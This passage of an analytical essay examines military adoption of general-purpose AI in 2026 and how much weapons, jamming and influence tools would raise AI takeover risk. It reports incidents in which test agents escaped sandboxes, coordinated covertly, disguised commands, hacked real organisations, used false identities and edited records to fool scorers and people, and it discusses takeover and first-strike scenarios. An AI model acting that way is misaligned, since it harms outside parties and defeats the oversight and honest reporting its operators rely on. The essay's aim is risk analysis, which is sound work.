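Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner, takes a similar view in the same article. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company sells the alternative. His products can also do more than their narrow design suggests, because an agent built on a language model can plan even if the model was trained on military manuals.

### General-purpose models in the Pentagon

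The Pentagon announced in a January 2026 memo that it would become an "AI-first" force "across all components", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes the Pentagon strategy's aim of putting leading American AI models "directly in the hands of" three million civilian and military staff, at every classification level.

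Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also gave a speech at SpaceX that month, in which KJZZ quotes him as saying that the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may have meant the alignment of AI systems, which would make this the deployment-pressure argument stated by someone under that pressure. But he had just been complaining about slow committees, so he may have meant agreement among officials. On either reading, he was telling his department to accept less checking in return for speed.

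The war with Iran began in late February, according to the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. The policy came earlier, so the war did not cause it. Hegseth's stated reason was a race that he expected to continue "for the foreseeable future". This fits the doubt Kempkey and colleagues expressed about whether smaller wars add anything to ordinary rivalry.

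The main channel for general-purpose models is GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would be available there. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, the department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform within five months. That is over two-fifths of the three million who were meant to have access. Most of this use is probably office work, and a chatbot that answers questions is not a general agent. But this use gets a large workforce used to relying on general-purpose models before anyone gives those models permission to act.

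Targeting software has moved in the same direction. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Project Maven began in 2017 as image-recognition programs that detected and classified objects in surveillance data. Palantir later took it over and built it into the Maven Smart System, which NATO also uses. In late 2024 Palantir began offering Claude, Anthropic's language model, to American defence and intelligence agencies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Iran war was the first in which American forces used AI at scale to select targets, and it links Claude to that use. It is not public how much of the selection a language model did and how much image recognition did.

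The war also produced the clearest example of such targeting going wrong. On 28 February a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 157 people, about 123 of them children, according to United Nations investigators cited by The Western Journal. Judging by the reported causes, the strike was an accident. The Western Journal also cites Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal review, which blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, stressed that someone had missed an analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information.

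The Decoder adds that the military expects AI to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. This suggests another route to general agents besides the one in the indirect argument, in which narrow or poorly connected systems lead to a terrible mistake and the proposed fix is more AI to connect them. Whether that AI would be a general agent depends on the design. A narrow program that checks every proposed target against a list of schools would also be a fix, and perhaps a better one than a general agent.

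In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons, arguing that such models were not yet reliable enough. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* recounts that the government briefly banned the company. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use Grok, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to provide AI technology. One company's refusal therefore did little to limit the military's access to general-purpose models. The agreements do not show that anyone has since put a language model in charge of a weapon, and public evidence of that is lacking.

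### China and smaller states

The study from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the American approach as favouring models built for particular military domains, such as Maven. In its main Chinese example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human direction. This university research does not establish what Chinese forces use in the field. But China has a policy of drawing civilian technology into its armed forces, and its laws require companies to help the security services when asked, so a capable civilian model could move into military use quickly.

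Smaller states may adopt general-purpose models before they have good narrow ones. Building a specialised military model requires experts, computing power and data that many countries lack. According to the Belfer Center study, they can instead license a general-purpose model and adapt it, now that several leading companies have dropped their bans on military use. Such a country would have general-purpose AI without ever having led in narrow systems, which weakens the idea that narrow success has to come first. Narrow success could still speed up adoption in the countries that have it.

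### The GAO's review of ten projects

The best evidence on how carefully the Pentagon is proceeding comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a review published on 14 October 2026, it surveyed ten officials who were working on ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in the department. The projects included software to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The GAO compared them with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring in use, among other things. KJZZ reports these results:

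| What officials told the GAO | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI principles | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

Most of those involved had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage, so current gaps may close before deployment. The count of six can also mislead, because a team that has identified risks has at least looked for them, and KJZZ's description of the review does not establish whether the other four teams looked and found none. Ten officials' accounts of their own work cannot represent 300 projects.

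The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project teams about the principles, was authorised in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and clarify what the oversight office must do. The Pentagon agreed, but by 22 October it had done neither.

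Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are a memo and not a formal instruction. The GAO's counts are consistent with speed taking priority over caution, but also with a large bureaucracy losing interest in an old memo. They also do not show whether the general-purpose projects were handled less carefully than the narrow ones, which is the most important comparison for the argument about deployment pressure.

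### The Chinese ship

The most serious known incident involving a general-purpose model began in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September.

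Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes their account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it, and discovered the error.

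CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the difference is small, because the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a separate request, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*.

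This was an accident, judged by whose objective the harm would have served, and people stopped it in time. The chatbot failed at its task, because the officers wanted to stop a shipment of nuclear parts and boarding this ship would not have done that. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the model was pursuing an aim of its own. If troops had boarded and China had responded with force, the accident would have led to escalation. It was not a loss of control, because officials could still cancel the operation and did.

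One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may overstate the danger. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on bad map information. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists and led to a grave diplomatic crisis, but not to war. It also shows that intelligence staff can make this kind of mistake without AI.

Besides the error itself, AI contributed speed and a convincing appearance. Military readers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and the analyst's second use of AI put an unchecked guess into that format. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Defense One cites research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the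 answers, and sometimes relied on an answer they knew to be wrong. This makes the analyst's behaviour less surprising, although the research was not about intelligence analysts.

The case supports the worry about detection better than the worry about an arms race. Different parts of the military use different AI tools and have no common rule for verifying the output, so a false claim could pass through several offices before anyone asked where it came from. The war with Iran also fits the category Kempkey and colleagues write about, which includes wars between a great power and a smaller one. But a lead in narrow targeting software was not why the analyst was using the chatbot. The analyst used a general-purpose tool, which Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project told the Daily Caller News Foundation had not been designed for that work.

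Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons would hardly have helped. It requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Commanders did exercise judgement over the ship, but the information they relied on was false until shortly before the boarding.

### Has military AI stayed narrow?

The American armed forces as a whole no longer use only narrow AI. In 2017, the best-known military AI project was software for recognising objects in images. By 2026, more than a million staff had used general-purpose models, and the Pentagon had announced agents for battle management and a strategy that extends them to the kill chain. Weapons have changed less. Public evidence suggests that the systems that steer drones or shoot down missiles still do one job each, and that the general-purpose models mostly help people to read, write and plan.

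The record supports only a modest version of the indirect argument. Civilian companies developed language models for civilian customers, and the Pentagon adopted them when they became available, as it probably would have done without Maven. But Maven already collected data from many sources, had trained users and was part of the targeting process, so adding a language model to it was much easier than building all of that around one. A lead in narrow systems may therefore matter more because it gives an army the connections to data, users and targeting that a general agent needs than because it frightens rivals.

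That remains an inference from one country's experience over less than a year, much of it reported by anonymous officials. Testing it would require comparing armies that had advanced narrow systems before capable language models arrived with armies that did not, to see which were first to let agents act. Secrecy makes this difficult. It also hides the most useful evidence against the inference, because cases in which a commander tries an agent, distrusts it and goes back to narrow software are seldom reported.

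## How much would a misaligned general agent gain from military tools?

How much danger an army adds by connecting a general agent to its weapons and sensors depends on what the agent could already do without them. One argument suggests that the connection would hardly change the risk of an AI takeover, because an agent able to take control from humanity would not need human-built weapons, and an agent that did need them would be too weak to take control even with their help. If this argument is right, a lead in targeting or jamming has almost no bearing on the worst outcomes, though a misaligned agent could still use the tools to do lesser harm.

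The claim that a strong misaligned agent would gain little from existing military tools has some support. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, list weapons development among the ways a misaligned AGI might gain power, since it could design weapons more powerful than any that people control. Such an AI would have little use for current target detectors, and it might not need weapons at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running.

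Weak agents would have a different problem, because weapons do not help an agent hide. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) argue that a deliberately built malevolent AI would use armed force only as a last resort, because people would notice it. They do think a "sufficiently advanced" AI could exploit existing nuclear weapons, many of which are in ageing, underfunded facilities, but the dilemma is about whether an AI that advanced would need them.

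Both claims can be true and the dilemma can still fail, because an agent might fall between strong and weak. The arsenal-overhang argument is about agents that could, for example, deceive a few officers, break into some networks and survive a few weeks of pursuit, but could not defeat a government.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic makes the dilemma easier to test. Let m be the chance that a misaligned agent is operating, and a the chance that it gains access to military tools. Let s0 be its chance of a successful takeover without the tools, and s1 its chance with them. The risk of a takeover is then

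m × [(1 − a) × s0 + a × s1], which equals m × s0 + m × a × (s1 − s0).

The term m × s0 is the risk if no agent could reach the tools, and m × a × (s1 − s0) is the risk the tools add. According to the dilemma, s1 − s0 is close to zero for every agent.

The numbers below are illustrative and are not based on data. Suppose m is 0.1 and a is 0.2, so m × a is 0.02.

| Agent | s0 | s1 | Risk without tools | Added by tools | Total risk |
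|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.00038 | 0.00048 |
| Middling | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The tools raise the risk from the middling agent most, by half a percentage point. That is five times the increase for the strong agent and about 13 times the increase for the weak one. The weak agent gains most in proportion, with the tools multiplying its chance of success by 20. They multiply the middling agent's chance by six and raise the strong agent's by about 6%.

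Each of these figures could mislead if quoted alone. Military tools increase the risk from the weak agent twentyfold, but the total is still below one in 2,000. The strong agent is by far the most dangerous, yet keeping it away from military tools would lower the risk by only about 1%. With an agent like that, almost all the benefit comes from reducing m, by not building it or by aligning it properly. Denying the middling agent the tools halves the risk.

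The example holds m and a constant, but real values would probably differ between agents. Armies might give a weak agent access more readily because it seems harmless, while a strong agent might arrange its own access. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its source code to foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. If the strong agent always gained access, a would be 1 and the tools would add 0.005, the same as for the middling agent in the table. But rules about which agents may use the tools would not help in that case, because the agent would get around them.

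The numbers also depend on what counts as success. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND describes looking with two colleagues for ways an AI could make humanity extinct. They concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. If success means extinction, access to nuclear weapons therefore raises s1 very little for any agent.

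A takeover requires far fewer deaths than extinction, so nuclear weapons could matter much more in a takeover. An agent would still have reason not to fire them. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. An agent that lacks the last of these depends on human workers to run power stations and make computer chips. Starting a nuclear war would destroy that support, so the agent might gain more from threatening one.

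### How long agents stay in the middle

A defender of the dilemma could accept the table but reply that agents of middling ability will exist only briefly. If AI systems quickly improved themselves from weak to strong, armies might never connect a middling one to anything important.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI capable of improving itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people have reason to fear more capable AI. If he is right, progress may be slower and agents may stay at intermediate capability levels for longer, so military tools would matter more. But companies may improve AI systems even if the systems would not choose to improve themselves.

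There may also be fewer strong agents than the dilemma assumes. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures states can use to protect their nuclear deterrents. If so, a very capable AI might still have a chance of success well below 0.9, in the range where tools make a large difference. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical that people can judge this, and compare it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But the comparison equally weakens the dilemma, because people who cannot foresee a superintelligence's methods cannot be confident that it would have no use for existing weapons.

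An agent might also act before it became strong. Rendall and colleagues argue that people's only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it reached superintelligence. People might fear that it was about to gain the advantage, and the AI might expect them to shut it down, so each side could have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. This would make a takeover attempt more likely at the stage when military tools help the agent most.

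Present systems seem to belong near the weak end. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports Bengio and colleagues' finding that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, it would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. An army that connects an agent to its networks gives it that access without making it any more capable. Axios also points to recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so an assessment of today's systems may soon be out of date.

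### Influence: a skill that general models already have

The evidence is best for influence, because researchers have measured how well general-purpose models persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The paper first appeared in June and later added a follow-up survey from September. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to persuade by providing information.

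In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, then rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best in most groups could win £1,000.

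| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. The restriction cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted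 how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

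Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare these models with specialised influence systems, so their study does not show that general models match them. It does suggest that a general agent can be very persuasive in conversation without military software, though specialised training might make it more persuasive. The researchers released only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts labelled with each participant's change in opinion could help someone train a persuasion model.

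A military influence system would mainly give a misaligned agent more reach. It has accounts, phone numbers, messaging channels and records of who responded before. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of online content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer, so for mass persuasion reach can matter more than skill. An agent that could write to a whole region through an army's approved channels would also avoid the identity checks that keep AI systems off many platforms.

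The effects also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An agent trying to change a population's opinions permanently would have to keep talking to people, which again requires reach.

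To persuade a single officer, an agent may need an effect that lasts only an hour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) imagines an AI in a nuclear command system that gives harmless-looking justifications while steering towards authorising a launch. The agent needs no influence system here either, only a role as a trusted adviser. Whether it would succeed is unclear, because the experiments used paid volunteers discussing public policy, whereas officers have training, colleagues and usually some other source of information.

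### Targeting: sensors, data and weapons

Targeting depends much more on things an agent cannot produce by itself. Training methods for image detectors are public, and a capable general agent could probably write and train one. But a detector for military vehicles needs many labelled pictures of them, taken by similar sensors in similar conditions, and armies classify much of this material. Once trained, the detector needs a live feed from drones, aircraft or satellites. Commercial satellite images could reveal a base or a bridge, but they rarely show where a truck is now.

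Even perfect detections do no damage until someone or something acts on them. An agent trying to take control would gain less from an excellent detector on an isolated computer than from a mediocre one connected to thousands of armed drones. Most of the difference between s0 and s1 therefore comes from the sensors, data links and weapons, and the detector's quality matters mainly once it is connected to them.

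General models may also be catching up with specialised detection software. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated paper from a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, lists reliable object identification among AI's weaknesses at the time of writing. As general models get better at interpreting images, a specialised detector will add less to what an agent can already do, though better software does not replace a camera above the battlefield in the same way.

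Automation makes the weapons more useful to an agent. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that automated factories, weapons, drones and power grids seem much easier for a misaligned AI to control than equivalents that depend on human labour. He adds that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time dangerous AI exists. This is a good answer to the dilemma, which treats an agent as simply strong enough or not, because an agent too weak to command an army of people, who can refuse, argue or leave, may still be able to control automated weapons.

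A military specialist whom Rodriguez interviewed for 80,000 Hours argues that the dramatic change in warfare will come more from command and control than from the drones themselves, because swarms could coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can. If so, an agent would gain the most by taking over the software that directs the drones. It would then control every drone instead of just one, as well as the reports that people receive about them.

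An agent could also misuse targeting software without access to any weapon, by adding false entries to a target list or removing real ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) claims that autonomous systems already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them, and cites Project Maven as an example. The public record does not support a claim that strong, since Maven's operators are supposed to approve targets. But the risk the paper describes does not require full autonomy. If officers can properly check only some of the entries, an agent needs permission to edit the list and enough skill to make a few false entries look ordinary.

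### Jamming: transmitters and signal libraries

Jamming is the hardest of the three capabilities for a general agent to reproduce. A model can work out which frequency to block, but blocking it takes a physical transmitter that is powerful enough and close enough to the receiver. An agent without access to military jammers might misuse ordinary radio equipment, which has much less power and range.

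Precise jamming also depends on a signal library, a set of recordings matched to the radars and radios that produce them. Militaries build these libraries over years, using aircraft, ships and listening stations, and keep them secret. Without a library, an agent with a transmitter could still drown out a band of frequencies, but it would find it harder to single out one air-defence radar or imitate its signals. Jammers that learn unfamiliar signals during use make the library less important, so progress in narrow jamming software could make stolen or hijacked transmitters more useful to such an agent.

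The most worrying use of military tools would be against the people trying to stop the agent. They would have to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out, communicating at nearly every step. Jammers could disrupt communication for people who depend on radio, such as pilots, ships' crews, troops in the field and anyone relying on a mobile phone near the transmitter.

Jammers cannot interrupt much else. Data centres and headquarters mostly use cables, which radio jamming does not affect, and a technician can still drive to a building and cut its power. Other receivers can also locate a strong jammer, and an army can then destroy it. If the agent sends orders to its own drones by radio, jamming may block those too. A hostile agent would probably do more damage to communications by breaking into telephone and internet networks, which requires no military equipment.

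Jamming would matter most where a short delay is enough to do harm. Suppose an agent has sent armed unmanned boats towards a port, and the navy finds out and orders them back. If a jammer blocks the order for an hour, the boats may attack before it arrives. Jamming already gives armies a reason to build weapons that keep working without a link, and such weapons would continue the attack. Delay could also be dangerous in a nuclear crisis, when a government that suddenly lost contact with its ships might think an attack had begun.

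An agent might therefore need military equipment to jam anything and still gain little from having it. Influence is nearly the reverse, because the agent already has most of the skill but could have much more effect with greater reach. The calculation doesn't show this contrast because s1 covers all the tools together. Some tools may also be worth much more in combination than separately. For example, a jammer that delays a recall order adds nothing to a takeover unless the agent also controls whatever the order would recall.

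### Whether a self-improving AI would seek military power anyway

The calculation treats access to military tools as something that happens to an agent by chance. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that it would be no accident. "Convergent" here describes goals that many different agents would adopt because they help with almost anything else, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Turchin and Denkenberger add military power to the list. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

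1. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or that aims to exist for a very long time, will come into conflict with others whose goals differ.
2. Its opponents would include its own creators, who may switch it off, as well as states, rival AI developers and other AI systems.
3. To be sure of reaching its goals, it has to be able to defeat them, so it acquires the means to do so.

They apply this even to an AI that means well, since it could not protect people from a hostile AI that had defeated it.

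How violent a takeover would be depends on how far ahead the AI is. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI with very advanced technology could probably achieve dominance without killing anyone. Their "Young AI", which is very close to the middling agent in the table, would have less ability and less time, so it would choose simpler and more brutal methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly simple biological weapon or releasing a computer virus that affects existing robots. To benefit, it would need its own energy source and a safe location.

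Existing arsenals would also be more useful to a misaligned agent if other AI systems with similar abilities arrived around the same time, because it could not easily defeat them. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were each due to succeed at a random time within one year, the first two successes would come about eight hours apart. They admit that the true gap would be longer because most AI teams work on narrow systems.

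They also expect the dangerous AI to come from a military project, which affects *a* in the calculation. An AI that rebels early has to escape its owners and improve itself at the same time. An AI that cooperates with power-seeking owners gets their protection, money and help when something breaks, and could still turn on them after they win. On this account, an army gives an agent military tools because the agent is useful, and gives the most useful agents the most access, so the agent doesn't need to break in.

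Their list of what an advanced military AI might do covers strategic planning, direct control of forces, nuclear warning and retaliation, weapons manufacture and cyberattack. They suggest that autonomous weapons, the lowest layer of such a system, may be its safest part. This fits the view that an agent would gain more from command software than from any single weapon.

A reader's comment beneath an online copy of *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* suggests that the Young AI would also hamper retaliation by shutting down rival countries' electricity grids and interrupting communications around its own base. The reader calls this trivial for an AI with access to the right systems but offers no evidence. The AI would do this by hacking, so military jammers would contribute little.

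Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change their will without negotiation, along with strategies for winning a contest for global dominance. An AI that manipulated its overseers into leaving it switched on would be militarising in this sense, even if it never sought weapons such as drones. The claim that a self-improving AI would seek military power is therefore more plausible under this definition than under the ordinary one, but only the ordinary definition bears on targeting software and jammers.

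Its starting assumption is also open to doubt. Salib's argument that AI systems may have reason not to improve themselves applies to it directly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a broader objection. He separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many different goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts the first but denies that the third follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

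For AI, the objection is that a slightly misaligned agent may still care enough about people to reject a takeover. Thorstad notes that the standard examples of AI learning the wrong goals mostly involve very simple systems. When he told a language model that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is reassuring about the model's understanding, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because the question was hypothetical and the model had no tools, was under no pressure and had nothing to gain.

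Thorstad's objection applies to m in the calculation. If only one misaligned agent in ten would try to take over, the relevant m falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the tools add a tenth as much risk for every agent. They still double the risk from the middling agent, because its risk without the tools falls by the same factor. The objection does less to rule out smaller losses of control. The agent at the bridge was pursuing a clean log, not power over humanity, and the jammer helped it deceive the brigade.

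## How general agents have behaved with tools and in simulated wars

How much military tools add to the risk of a takeover depends partly on how often general agents exceed the scope people give them. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents under test had attacked or interfered with real computer systems. These agents had computers and internet connections but no weapons. Other research gives language models large arsenals, but only in simulated wars.

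### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached the systems of other outside organisations.

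The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. One agent did much of the organising beforehand and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often split up and passed on.

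The agents were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, in which the flaw they were supposed to use did not let anyone into the program. The agents soon found a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject those flags. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check the record, and the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

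Fortune (2026) reported earlier that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's version is probably more accurate because its team read the agents' messages and reasoning. In both accounts, the agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

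OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit particular flaws, but they pursued the score instead. This was misalignment rather than just poor performance, and it resembles the behaviour of the imaginary agent at the bridge, which tried to keep attacks out of the log. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment. At least one refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

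METR also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Some agents risked their own passing scores by running experiments to get information for the others. Testing each agent alone would have missed this cooperation.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on these models for the evaluation, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the protections on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. But even without those protections, people had chances to notice. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

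METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand extremely long transcripts. They saw almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. One investigator, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair for the coordination, which nobody had designed. It is less clear how often the same models would behave this way on tasks they could complete, because impossible tasks gave so many of them the same reason to cheat.

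### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading AI models for the British government, found a similar problem in its own work that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, which were unevenly spread:

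| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent failures. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

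AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity. By mistake, its instructions also led the agent in a number of runs to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The agents had no instructions against deceiving people or attacking outsiders, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need them.

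AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The volunteer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. The team had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

These agents were pursuing their assigned task, using methods that AISI would have forbidden if it had thought of them. That is a milder failure than the one at OpenAI, where the agents pursued the score instead of the task. AISI has mixed evidence on when its agents recognised that they were dealing with real people and how far they treated the situation as fiction.

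### Anthropic's disclosures

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Six runs is about one in 23,500, but that rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other runs had a live internet connection.

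The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, while the machines were in fact online. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. In each incident the model's task was to break into a fictional company, and what it did when the target turned out to be real depended on the model:

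- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of them, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained passwords and a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later. It then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company that had installed the package. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that the internet was simulated.
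- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it worked out that the company was real.

Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not reached the third when it published the report.

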